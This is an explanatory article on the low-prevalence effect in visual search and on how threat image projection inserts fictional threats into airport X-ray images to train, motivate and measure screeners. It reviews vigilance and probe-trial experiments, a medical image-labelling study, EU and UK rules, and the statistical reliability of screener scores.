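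Most checkpoints could expect far fewer than 30% of alarms to be correct. With a false alarm rate of 20%, at least 8% of bags would have to contain explosives to reach that figure. In the worked case of a million images, fewer than 2% of alarms are correct, even though the machine correctly classifies about 95% of both targets and non-targets.

One remedy is to let the machine decide on alarms instead of the screener. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared this with marking alarms on screen for screeners to judge, and with no automation. Automated decisions gave the best combined detection by people and machine, with slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable in operation. Marking alarms on screen also helped, and screeners with less than a year's experience became much better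 at detecting explosives.

Some medical software changes only the order of the images. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 AI devices that move suspicious scans forward in the queue, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The radiologist still sees the same prevalence over a whole day, but within an hour it may be high at the front of the queue and low at the back. This could matter if searchers judge prevalence from their last few dozen images. The paper's simulations do not cover misses, but they show that patients with urgent conditions that no device is designed to detect can wait substantially longer.

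### What nobody sees in the discarded stream

Most of these experiments either set the prevalence by hand or imitated the machine's marks. None had the same professionals search a full stream of images and then the stream that a real filter passed, at a prevalence close to that of a checkpoint. Such a test would have to separate the effect of seeing targets more often from the effect of seeing harmless images that look more like targets. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that there are only a few studies even of software that marks suspicious bags.

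The filter's misses are hard to measure, too. In the worked case, a random sample of 10,000 discarded images would have only about a 40% chance of containing any target. To expect ten targets, an auditor would have to search about 190,000 images, and the prevalence would be so low that the auditor would probably miss many of the ten. Inserting known targets before the filter avoids this problem, because the operator can count how many the filter discards without anyone searching for them.

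## Do inserted targets help people find real ones?

Known targets that get through a filter also reach the reviewer, who then sees targets more often than if there were only real ones. In experiments, adding targets usually helps people find real targets that look like the added ones. Recent gains are modest, roughly six to eight percentage points, and people have not become better at finding a type of target that the researchers never added.

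Few other remedies have worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect shrank when people had to pick the most target-like item in every display, but came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked them whether that item was a target.

### Artificial signals for radar operators and inspectors

During the Second World War, radar operators sometimes failed to report targets that should have been obvious. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, recounts that checks of the equipment found nothing wrong, so people suspected the operators' attention had lapsed. One proposed remedy was to add "artificial signals" so that operators had more to find. Garvey and colleagues studied this in 1959 and Baker in 1960, and Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, later tested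 it for sonar crews.

R. T. Wilkinson's *Artificial 'signals' as an aid to an inspection task* (1964) tested whether adding artificial signals helps people detect real ones. According to Reece's *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (1973), people listened to tones against white noise for an hour a day and had to tell 0.37-second tones from half-second ones. Each hour contained eight real signals. Wilkinson then added 40 artificial ones and varied how much feedback people got on their answers.

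| Artificial signals | Feedback | Real signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | None | 47% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Reduced | 72% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Full | 90% |
| 40, different from the real ones | Full | 62% |

With full feedback and identical signals, people went from detecting about three of the eight real signals to detecting about seven. Most of that gain depended on the feedback. (Reece's summary has the different signals helping more than the identical ones, which is the reverse of Wilkinson's figures.)

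People also raised more false alarms when Wilkinson added signals, so part of the gain probably came from a looser criterion, though the hit rates don't show how much. Going from 40% to 90% hits raises z(H) by about 1.5. If a looser criterion had caused that whole increase, a false-alarm rate of 1% on the ordinary tones would have risen to about 21%. Feedback may also have improved d', since it gave people 40 chances an hour to learn what a slightly short tone sounds like.

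Some researchers used "artificial signal" differently, to mean a dummy that breaks the monotony but doesn't resemble a target. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested such signals on US National Guard trainees. Twenty red lamps in a circle lit up one after another, and the trainees pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light, which happened 12 times an hour. Three groups of 20 trainees also had to respond to a green light six or 12 times an hour, or to a loud tone six times an hour. Over 135 minutes, these groups found no more failed lamps than a group with no added signals, and they tended to find slightly fewer. In other experiments in the series, ten-minute rests and visits from a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant did raise detection.

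Reece had more success with dummies that were nearly targets. Three groups of ten students watched lines flash up for an hour and pressed a button when one was one or two millimetres longer than usual. Four of these target lines appeared every quarter of an hour. The first group saw only these, and detected significantly fewer by the end. The second group saw more targets in the second half of the hour. The third group instead saw a few lines that were even longer than the targets, which they had to ignore. Detection did not decline significantly in the second or third group.

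With ten people per group and so few signals, that is weak evidence that the groups differed. If they did, it was probably because the students had to inspect Reece's dummies as closely as the targets to tell them apart, whereas nobody could mistake a green light for a dead lamp. Reece also cites a 1965 experiment by Budin in which a few dummies steadied performance but a large number made it decline faster.

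These signals lasted only moments, so the results apply better to watching a live feed than to searching a still image at one's own pace, which needs its own experiments. On Adams's simulated air-defence display, changes stayed visible for 20 seconds, and people reported virtually all of them during three-hour sessions, although their responses became slower.

### Adding targets to a self-paced search

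Only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 worked. It was a burst of common targets, a self-paced version of Wilkinson's method. Volunteers searched for guns and knives, which rarely appeared, and got no feedback except during a short block in the middle of the task, when half the displays contained a weapon. After each answer in that block, the display stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, along with a message of praise for finding it or a notice that the person had missed it.

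A burst interrupts people's real work for its whole length. In January 2026, Mark Becker and three colleagues published *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which reports four experiments on scattering the added targets through the search instead. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes, with 12 items in each display. Everyone searched one block of 250 ordinary displays without feedback, 25 of which contained a T. In another block, they also searched 50 extra displays with feedback, added to the 250 ordinary ones. Half of the students got the extra displays as a burst in the middle of the block, with a T in half of them. The other students got them as probe trials at random points, all with a T.

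Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, by amounts that did not reliably differ. The probes raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25%, while the burst raised it only to 17%. But by the rough rule from the 2005 tool experiment, that gap in prevalence would change the hit rate by only two or three percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

Every probe contained a target, so all 50 feedback messages said that a T had been there, and none confirmed a correct "no" or reported a false alarm. Schwark and colleagues had to lie to searchers to make targets seem this common, but an employer can achieve much the same effect truthfully by inserting realistic targets.

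### The type that never appeared

In the first experiment, the added targets were the same ones people were looking for. But real searchers look for many things at once, and no one can insert them all. Becker's group therefore had 160 students look for either a T or an O. Half of the other shapes resembled a T, and the other half were Qs, which resemble an O. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary displays. The group then added 50 probes and varied how many showed each letter.

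The table shows how much the hit rate for real targets changed, in standard deviations, when the researchers added probes. It also shows the change that the rough rule would predict from how often each letter appeared, counting the probes.

| Probes showing the letter | Displays containing it | Rough rule's prediction | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 7.5% | −2 points | −0.16 (not significant) |
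| 10 of 50 | 12.5% | +1 point | 0.25 |
| 25 of 50 | 20% | +4 points | 0.70 |
| 40 of 50 | 27.5% | +6 points | 0.60 |
| 50 of 50 | 32.5% | +7 points | 0.82 |

Except for the middle row, the order is the one prevalence predicts. Each student's score in that row is an average across both letters, which makes the scores less noisy and so inflates a change measured in standard deviations.

Students got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in the probes. With 67 students in that condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.08 standard deviations, so a useful benefit is unlikely and a moderate loss is possible. A loss would make sense because adding many targets of one type lowers the relative prevalence of every other type. Here, the added displays reduced that letter's share from 10% to 7.5% of displays, and from half to less than a fifth of all targets.

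### What the eye tracker showed

Someone who comes across more targets might search for longer, accept weaker evidence or look in better places. To separate these possibilities, Becker's group tracked the eye movements of 32 students as they looked for a T or an O among 24 shapes. One letter made up 80% of the inserted targets and the other made up 20%. The students found 75.6% of the real targets when extra targets were inserted and 68.0% when none were.

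The probes changed where the students looked but did not make them search more of the display. On displays without a target, they looked at an average of 16.8 shapes with probes and 16.5 without. When most of the probes contained Ts, students favoured Ls over Qs for roughly their first dozen fixations, and when most contained Os, they favoured Qs. Psychologists call this guidance, the steering of attention towards items that share features with an expected target. Guidance matters because people stop searching early. A student who will inspect only 17 of 24 shapes is more likely to find the target by looking at the likeliest shapes first.

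The misses fit this account. The share of all real targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. The remaining improvement, in targets they looked at but didn't report, was small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence that guidance favoured one letter is less clear. Students found more of both letters when there were probes, and the extra gain for the common letter was not statistically reliable here. The researchers also can't rule out that probes made students search longer in general. In their other three experiments, which had only 12 shapes per display, students took between 0.13 and 0.23 seconds longer to answer "no" correctly when there were probes. If guidance also steers those extra looks, a longer search would still mostly find targets that resemble the probes.

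Becker's group interpreted the lack of extra false alarms as a sign that probes improve sensitivity rather than loosening the criterion. That is hard to establish when people almost never raise a false alarm. For a student with false alarms on 1% of empty displays, a criterion shift large enough to lift hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms to about 1.8%, or one extra false alarm in 120 empty displays. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d' or c. In a harder search, where harmless items can be mistaken for targets, added targets may well lead to more false alarms, as they did with guns and knives in 2007.

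### How much of the benefit is feedback?

Wilkinson's listeners gained little from added signals until they also got feedback. In their fourth experiment, Becker's group tested whether probes also help little without feedback. One letter again appeared in 80% of the probes. One group of 43 students got feedback after each probe, while another 38 students had no way to distinguish probes from ordinary displays.

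Probes raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, and the gain did not differ reliably between them. The students' hit rate for the commonly probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common, and the table for their second experiment is consistent with this.

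The researchers still recommend feedback, partly because it makes sure people see the target in every probe. Without feedback, students missed about 30% of the probe targets, and an unnoticed target can't make targets seem more common. The researchers' other reason is that the feedback group had a higher overall hit rate, 75.1% against 68.0%. That average includes the block without probes, in which nobody got feedback. Some of those students had already done the probe block, so the effect of feedback could have carried over, but the groups may also have differed from the start. Detection of the rarely probed letter improved only in the feedback group, but the reported p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test gives about 0.08. Feedback might extend the benefit to rarely probed targets, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

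These results roughly agree with Wilkinson's about the effect of meeting more targets and conflict mainly on the effect of feedback. Wilkinson's identical signals without feedback raised z(H) by 0.18, and the probes in the fourth experiment raised it by 0.17, although Wilkinson had to multiply the number of targets by six and Becker's group only doubled the rate. Feedback raised z(H) by about another 1.4 for Wilkinson's listeners but by no reliable amount for the students.

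Feedback probably helped the listeners because they had something to learn. Everyone knows what a T looks like, so showing students a missed T teaches them only that Ts are present, whereas a listener who hears that a tone was a signal also learns how short a signal is. Bergum and Lehr's results fit this explanation. Their signal, a lamp failing to light, was as unmistakable as a T, and trainees with an indicator of their hits and misses did only slightly and unreliably better than those without one. Whether the indicator covered all of the signals or half made no clear difference. A disassembled bomb in an X-ray is surely more like Wilkinson's tones than like a T, so the null result on feedback is a poor reason to leave feedback out of a job where targets are hard to recognize. Adams also reports that training with feedback after each response gave a stable improvement on the more complex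 air-defence display.

### Known cases on a medical labelling platform

The students were searching letters for course credit. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of added targets in actual work. The study used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, often to train AI systems. The app mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled ones, and contestants can't tell beforehand which are which. It gives them feedback on the known images and ranks them by how they label those images.

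In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, 290 contestants judged whether photographs of white blood cells showed blast cells. A third of the images were known cases, on which contestants received feedback. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images for everyone, but their share of the known cases was 20% for some contestants and 50% for others. For the second group, this raised blasts to 30% of all the images.

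When 20% of the known cases were blasts, contestants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. At 50%, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer together. The unlabelled images were the same, so the mix of known cases alone had changed people's decisions about them. This looks like a shift in criterion, whereas Becker's group had seen more hits without a visible rise in false alarms. Differences between the tasks would explain the contrast. A blast cell can look very much like a normal cell, and there was only one cell to judge, so guidance could not help.

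Contestants may have shifted their criterion to win the prize, rather than because they misjudged how common blasts were. Only the known cases counted towards their rank, so the best criterion for winning depended on how common blasts were among those cases. Misses of 37.5% and false alarms of 12.5% give a d' of about 1.5. At that sensitivity, someone who wanted the most correct answers should use a criterion of about 0.9 when 20% of the scored images are blasts, and a neutral one when half are. Airports that require a minimum hit rate on fictional threats create a similar incentive.

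Epping and colleagues also found a use for known cases that doesn't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Some contestants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers averaged nine such answers for each image. With 20% blasts among the known cases, the averages were systematically too low once the researchers had adjusted each contestant's answers separately. Of the images with an average of roughly 30% to 40%, about three quarters were in fact blasts. Because the right answers to the known cases were available, the researchers could fit a correction:

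ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

In this formula, p is the crowd's average probability and f is the corrected one. The constant α stretches or compresses the probabilities, and β shifts them all up or down. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a 40% average becomes 64%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". After this correction, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts and gave false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts.

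Correcting only the individual contestants' answers raised their misses to around 60%, perhaps because each person had seen too few known cases to fit the correction reliably. The successful version needs several opinions on every image, and it can only recover a target that at least some people found suspicious. It would not catch a gun in a corner of the bag that none of them looked at.

Majority voting without a correction does not protect against errors when everyone shares the same bias. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and the majority verdict of seven students was wrong even more often. Similarly, if three independent reviewers each find 40% of targets, at least two of them will find a given target only 35% of the time.

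### What carries over to real targets

Inserted targets can help people find real ones even when the two are not identical. The guns and knives in the 2007 burst were different pictures from those in the rest of the search, yet people still found more of the guns and knives in the rest of the search. Becker's group found that inserting Ts did not help people find Os, but they had chosen letters with no features in common, which made the experiment a severe test of transfer. Real threats fall between these cases, since two pistols share a shape but a pistol and a knife may share little more than being metal. Becker's group suggests that inserting a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might make people readier for weapons in general, because people can also search by category, but they have not tested this.

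For now, it is safest to expect that an inserted target helps people find real targets that resemble it and does little or nothing for the others. Insertions would therefore, at best, leave detection of a new kind of weapon unchanged, and they would make that weapon rarer relative to everything else the reviewer finds.

The other obstacle is how often inserted targets appear. In the first experiment with probes, one display in six was a probe. If searchers judge prevalence from roughly their last four dozen images, as Wolfe and Van Wert estimated, those students' judgments always drew on about eight probes. At a rate of one fictional threat per 100 bags, the last four dozen bags would contain at least one only about 38% of the time. If bombs made up a tenth of those threats, the last four dozen bags would contain a fictional bomb about 5% of the time.

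## How does threat image projection work at airports?

Airports that use threat image projection insert a fictional threat into 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). At 4%, a set of 48 bags would contain at least one fictional threat about 86% of the time, more than twice as often as at 1%.

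### One insertion, step by step

Buser and colleagues studied a European airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million fictional threats over four years. The screeners rotated between four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes. At the X-ray machine, they logged in with a personal ID and inspected passengers' bags as the bags went through. They knew that the airport used TIP to monitor them, but not which bags would contain a fictional threat.

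The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 fictional threat images each, one for machines that take a single view of a bag and one for machines that take two. Each object appeared from four angles, so each library covered roughly 250 objects. At least 60% of the images showed homemade bombs, and 10% to 15% showed guns. Most of the rest showed knives. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

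The software inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags, choosing the threat and its position at random. If every image was equally likely to appear, a screener would see a fictional bomb about once every 55 bags and a fictional gun once every 230 to 340. An airport might reasonably want this mix because a bomb can destroy an aircraft, but the mix gives guns a low relative prevalence.

A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the image contained a fictional threat. If it did, the screener had to inspect the image again without it, because the bag was real and could still contain a real weapon. If there was no fictional threat, officers searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

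*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes systems that give screeners a set time to respond to a fictional threat and then display a message if they missed it. Telling screeners promptly that a threat is fictional also matters because officers might otherwise stop a lane and search a passenger over a fictional bomb.

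Suppose a screener inspects 1,000 bags, 29 of them with a fictional threat, finds 26 of the 29 and raises the alarm on 5% of the other bags. The system would report 26 hits, three misses and 49 alarms on bags with no fictional threat. The screener would get no message about the 922 bags that passed correctly without an alarm. Laboratory feedback constantly confirms "no" answers, which TIP therefore avoids, although the 49 needless alarms could still make the screener less willing to raise an alarm.

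The system stores each response to a fictional threat under the screener's ID, but false alarms are harder to count than hits. The cabin baggage systems that Hofer and Schwaninger studied recorded every alarm on a bag without a fictional threat as a "non-TIP alarm", even if the screener had found a real gun. The reports also left out the harmless bags that screeners correctly cleared, so the researchers had to estimate each screener's alarm rate from the average insertion rate.

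### Why X-ray images are easy to merge

In a photograph, an object in front hides whatever is behind it, and a convincing fake needs the right lighting and shadows. An X-ray beam passes through both objects, and each lets through a fixed share of the rays that reach it. The shares multiply:

share through both = share through the bag × share through the threat

If part of a bag lets through 60% of the X-ray beam and a threat lets through 50%, the two together let through 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, whichever the beam reaches first. The software can therefore multiply the X-ray of a passenger's bag and a stored X-ray of a gun point by point, and get nearly the same brightness as if the gun had been inside the bag.

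Baggage scanners also colour objects by material, which they estimate by comparing how much higher-energy and lower-energy X-ray radiation passes through. The same multiplication works separately at each energy. If the bag passes 60% of the higher-energy rays and 40% of the lower-energy ones, and the threat passes 50% and 20%, the merged values are 30% and 8%. The scanner can then choose a colour from those two values as it would for a real object. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the system must also process the threat and the bag in the same way, for instance by sharpening the edges of both equally.

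Multiplication also explains why the same gun can be obvious in one bag and nearly invisible in another. Over clothing that passes 60% of the beam, a threat that passes 50% lowers the total by 30 percentage points. Over a dense object that passes 2%, it lowers the total by only one percentage point. This also happens with real weapons, and Akcay and Breckon (2020) report that screeners detect threats much less well when passengers leave laptops in their bags. With random placement, the same fictional gun may be much harder for one screener to find than for another.

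An inserted threat can look implausible even when its brightness is right. The software may put a knife through the heel of a shoe or leave a gun at an odd angle among neatly packed clothes. An object's shape in an X-ray also depends on where it lies relative to the beam's source, so a stored image can look distorted in the wrong part of a bag. On a machine with two views, the threat has to appear in matching positions in both. Screeners notice some of these errors.

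### Whole stored bags and CT scanners

Airports can avoid live merging by showing a stored image of an entire bag with a threat already in it, which regulators call a combined threat image. Hofer and Schwaninger studied a library of such images for hold (checked) baggage. Experts had combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty, and the library also included the same bags without bombs.

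| | Threat added to a real bag | Whole stored bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bag around the threat | Different each time | Always the same |
| Position of the threat | Random | Fixed in advance |
| Quality control | Experts can check only the threat beforehand | Experts can check the complete image beforehand |
| False alarms | Hard to measure | Measurable with stored harmless bags |
| Where it works | Anywhere | Where screeners can't see the real bags |

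The last row shows why cabin baggage screeners have mostly seen synthetic threats inserted into images of real passengers' bags. A screener sitting beside the belt would notice if the bag on the screen was not on the belt. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore ruled out stored bag images for cabin baggage in 2005, but the problem depends on where the screener sits rather than on the type of baggage. Some airports now have screeners work at remote stations, where stored images could be practical.

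Computed tomography (CT) scanners make stored images of whole bags more attractive, because adding a threat to a CT image is difficult. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and calculates the density of the bag at each point in three dimensions. Objects can overlap in a flat X-ray when one lies above the other, but they can't occupy the same point in a bag. Software that adds a gun to a CT image therefore has to find an empty space that fits it or remove something to make room. The gun should also rest on something, because a screener who rotates the image could otherwise see it floating. Metal can cause streaks in the surrounding parts of a CT image, and a convincing insertion would have to imitate them.

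### From a US test plan to current use

Threat image projection (TIP) was part of the US government's response to the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, which directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of airport security. The FAA began developing a programme called SPEARS, which combined computer-based training away from the checkpoint with threats inserted during normal work. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the agency would test the insertions on a CT scanner for checked baggage at sites in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila.

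The CTX 5000's software cleared bags in which it found no sign of explosives and showed an operator only the bags that set off an alarm. Most of these alarms were false. The manufacturer, InVision, modified the system to insert stored images of whole bags, each with its own alarm. Supervisors could set the average insertion rate, how much it varied, and what share of the inserted alarms were true. A log file recorded who was on duty, when each image appeared, and what the operator decided and when. Because some of the inserted bags were harmless, the FAA could measure operators' false alarms as well as their hits.

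Cormier and Fobes expected screeners to get worse without TIP for two reasons. Screeners who never saw a bomb would forget the procedure for examining a suspicious image, which would lower their sensitivity (d'). They would also become reluctant to raise alarms that nearly always turned out to be false, which would push their criterion up. Cormier and Fobes also expected inserting images at irregular intervals to work much better than a fixed schedule.

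The evaluation set a lower bar for TIP than the theory did. New screeners would take a test away from the scanner, work for eight hours without TIP and two weeks with it, and then take a second test. TIP would meet the minimum standard if the two scores were roughly equal, so it could pass without improving anyone's detection.

TIP later spread well beyond the FAA's trial sites. The 333 cabin baggage screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study used a standard library based on FAA specifications and saw one fictional threat for every 50 bags. For hold baggage, the rate was one in 30. The defence technology company QinetiQ has supported TIP for cabin baggage in the UK for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

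Regulators are now adapting TIP to checkpoints where software checks the bags first. In February 2026, a task force of the European Civil Aviation Conference planned a paper on TIP for automated detection of prohibited items and for "image on alarm" screening, in which operators see only the bags that trigger an alarm (ECAC, 2026). Inserting a fictional threat before the detection software would test the software and the screener together, but the screener would never see the threats that the software missed. Inserting threats after the software, as on the CTX 5000, shows the screener all of them but requires a fabricated alarm.

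### What the rules require

The EU's public rules set no insertion rate. The main regulation, 2015/1998, which EUR-Lex publishes in the EU's online database of law, requires only that airports be able to adjust the percentage. As adopted in 2015, it also says that:

- threats must appear in varying positions, spread evenly across the images
- nothing may reveal a fictional threat before the system displays its message
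- messages must cover hits, misses, alarms with no fictional threat, and failed insertions that the screener could see
- each message must stay on the screen until the screener clears it
- the system must be able to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months.

For whole stored bags, airports must also take reasonable steps to prevent a screener from seeing the same image twice within 12 months.

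The regulation sets a minimum library size only for airports that want TIP to count as recurrent training. Screeners must normally do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. TIP can replace this if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The libraries Buser and colleagues describe would have been far too small to qualify.

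The size of the image library matters partly because screeners may remember images they have seen before. The screeners in that study saw an average of at least 410 fictional threats a year. If the software chose images at random, a screener who saw 410 would get about 74 repeats from a library of 1,000 images but about 14 from a library of 6,000.

EU screeners must recertify at least every three years by passing an image interpretation test and an evaluation of their performance at work. The regulation's provisions on TIP don't specify the hit rate below which screeners need retraining. The regulation leaves further technical requirements to Commission Decision C(2015) 8005, which may specify that rate. The Commission withheld a draft amendment to that decision because parts of it were classified, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation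 (EU) 2026/449* amended the public regulation in February 2026 but didn't change the provisions on TIP.

The UK kept its own version of the EU regulation after leaving the EU. A draft instrument, *The Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations 2026*, would revoke the UK version on 25 January 2027. TIP for cabin baggage also falls under the UK's National Aviation Security Programme, so the revocation would not necessarily end the requirement to use TIP.

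The Department for Transport controls and defines the TIP libraries used in the UK, according to its *Aviation security screening approved equipment list*, so airports can't just build their own. QinetiQ manages the set of objects from which companies make the images, checks the results and analyses the airports' TIP data every month for the government. In April 2026, the department changed its list of approved libraries to accommodate hold baggage, according to govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), a running log of changes to the government's page.

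The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Approval of TIP Management Systems (TMS) and Third-Party Integration Systems (3PI)* (2023) explains how companies get TIP systems for cabin baggage CT scanners approved. The authority gives prospective assessors the technical standards in separate documents during the application process. According to the authority, a screener's first recertification comes within 13 months of initial certification and includes meeting TIP performance criteria "where required". Its public guidance does not give the pass mark.

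Even less is public in the US, where federal rules on sensitive security information restrict disclosure of threat images, descriptions of them and performance data from screening systems. The TSA does not publish its current insertion rate, library size or minimum score.

### Four purposes

Airports use TIP to make targets more frequent, give screeners feedback, train them and measure their performance. Each purpose has different requirements.

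Making targets more frequent depends mainly on the insertion rate and on how closely the fictional threats resemble real ones. It requires no scores, and the experiments with letters suggest it can work without feedback. Its main drawback is the time spent inspecting bags again. At an insertion rate of 4%, a screener who finds every fictional threat has to inspect 40 of every 1,000 bags a second time, compared with 10 at a rate of 1%.

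To give feedback, the system must reveal the threat after each answer. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that this feedback could improve detection by motivating screeners, apart from anything it teaches them about bombs. An image of a pistol could still motivate a screener who already recognises pistols, but it would teach them little.

Training needs a varied library that includes threats people tend to miss. The EU regulation allows airports to use their most frequently missed TIP images in classroom training, combined with images of recently captured threats. Inserting threats during normal work spreads practice over months, which Cormier and Fobes expected to help people retain what they learned.

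To compare screeners fairly, each must face roughly the same difficulty. When threats and bags are random, that happens only if each screener sees a large number of threats. Replacing old images with new ones keeps the training fresh but makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Cormier and Fobes planned to assess individual screeners with separate tests, partly because supervisors sometimes helped with decisions at the scanner.

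Buser and colleagues note that some airports now reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores. Such incentives could encourage screeners to search harder for every kind of threat, but could also encourage them to learn what the fictional threats look like and search for those instead.

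## What does threat image projection measure and improve?

An airport that rewards or retrains screeners according to their TIP scores needs to know how much of each score is luck. A screener who finds 80 of 100 fictional threats has a hit rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A screener who finds 16 of 20 has the same hit rate, but the margin is about 18 points. The usual approximation is:

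margin = 1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/n]

Here H is the hit rate, n is the number of insertions, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. Halving the margin takes four times as many insertions.

If an airport retrained everyone who scored below 75% (an illustrative pass mark), a screener with a true hit rate of 80% would fail by bad luck about 20% of the time with 20 insertions, 9% with 100 and 1% with 345. Screeners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied averaged 345 insertions in six months. Scores for a single type of threat are much less certain. Guns made up 10% to 15% of that airport's fictional threats, so a screener would see about 35 to 50 guns in six months, and the margin of error around an 80% hit rate for guns would be 11 to 13 percentage points.

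### How many insertions make a score reliable?

Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance. Buser and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.7 as the usual minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

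Hofer and Schwaninger estimated reliability by comparing each screener's hit rate on even days with the same person's hit rate on odd days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. These figures are a little too pessimistic, because each half contains only half the insertions. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

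In this formula, r is the reliability of the original score and R is the reliability of a score from k times as many insertions. With k = 2, the correlation of 0.33 gives a reliability of 0.50, so half the variance in a seven-month score was still due to chance.

Hold baggage scores were far more reliable. Among 74 screeners, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months. The cabin screeners had found nearly all of their fictional threats, so there was little difference between screeners to measure. The hold baggage images were harder. They were also stored images of whole bags, so random placement of threats did not add chance variation to the scores.

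Buser and colleagues later showed that cabin scores can be reliable with enough insertions. They paired each screener's consecutive insertions, split the pairs at random and repeated this 10,000 times. The Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicted how reliability grew with the number of insertions. The table shows how many insertions each screener needed in the first and last half-years of the study, and what share of screeners had fewer.

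| Reliability | Insertions needed, late 2015 | Screeners with too few | Insertions needed, early 2019 | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

At the airport's insertion rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect about 3,200 bags to see 93 fictional threats and about 25,000 to see 728. By 2019, no screener saw enough fictional threats in six months for a reliability of 0.9.

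The number needed rose because screeners were finding more of the fictional threats. Chance errors in their scores shrank as the average hit rate climbed, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. They could not tell whether the screeners had become better at detecting threats or just more familiar with the images. A rising average TIP score is therefore weak evidence that an airport's screeners are finding more real threats.

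Chance also makes retraining look more effective than it is. At a reliability of 0.7, screeners who score 10 points below average would score only about 7 points below average the next time, even if their skill had not changed. An airport that retrains its lowest scorers and then checks their next TIP scores will see an improvement whether or not the training worked.

### Skill and readiness to raise an alarm

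A TIP hit rate also depends on both a screener's skill and their readiness to say yes. A screener with a d' of 2 who raises the alarm on 5% of harmless bags will find 64% of threats, but will find 87% if they raise it on 19% of harmless bags. They could pass a 75% mark just by sending nearly four times as many harmless bags for a search.

Screeners differ widely in how often they raise the alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners raised it on 0% to 19% of bags without a fictional threat, depending on the screener. Some of these alarms may have been real finds. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording those separately and counting them as hits, which would leave a usable false alarm rate.

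Some airports limit needless alarms as well as misses. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes software that fails screeners who don't meet the required hit rate or who raise too many alarms on bags without fictional threats. This stops screeners from passing by rejecting every bag, but two who pass can still differ a lot in skill.

Even d' can mislead when prevalence changes. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), 71 professional screeners searched simulated bags for an hour on two occasions, once with threats in 12.5% of bags and once with threats in 50%. When threats were rarer, their d' was higher and they answered faster. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) argues that screeners are unlikely to become both better and faster when there are fewer threats to find. A more plausible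 explanation is that the two bell curves of signal detection theory have different widths. The results fit a curve for harmless bags about 0.65 times as wide as the curve for bags with threats.

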